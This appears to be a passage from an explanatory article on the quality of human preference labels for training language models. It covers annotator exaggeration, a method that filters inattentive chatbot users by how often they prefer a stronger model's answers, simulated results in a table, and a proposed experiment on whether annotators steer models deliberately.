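A consistency test would also miss exaggeration and might reward it. If their answers were independent, an honest annotator who prefers one response by 1 would repeat their choice 61% of the time. If they exaggerated the difference to 2, they would repeat it 79% of the time and look more reliable.

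*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to filter preference labels from ordinary chatbot users, who may click without reading. Each user compares answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If people in general prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, an attentive user should pick it about 74% of the time, while someone who clicks at random will pick it about half the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from these picks and keeps the labels of the most attentive users.

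Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. The users either fell into two types, attentive and careless, or varied gradually in how attentive they were. A reward model supplied the attentive choices. The table shows how often the model trained on these labels beat the original model.

| Source of prompts | Users | All labels | Most attentive 80% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types | 63% | 67% |
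| UltraFeedback | Gradual | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Gradual | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in every case, by 1 to 6 percentage points. In the populations with two types, exactly 80% of users were attentive, so the filter kept the ideal share. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users then picked each side equally often. Real users also have different tastes. Someone who likes short answers might often prefer the weaker model for that reason, and the filter would treat them as careless.

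Neither study measured whether annotators deliberately steer a model. The crowdsourcing paper cites evidence of strategic misreporting in other settings, including weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and online workers who lie about their background to qualify for better-paid tasks, not to change a model.

A more direct test would give two random groups of annotators the same comparisons and tell only one group that their labels will shape a model they will use. That group's estimated weights would be larger if its members exaggerated or if they took more care, so the experiment would also need to measure effort, for example by time spent reading.
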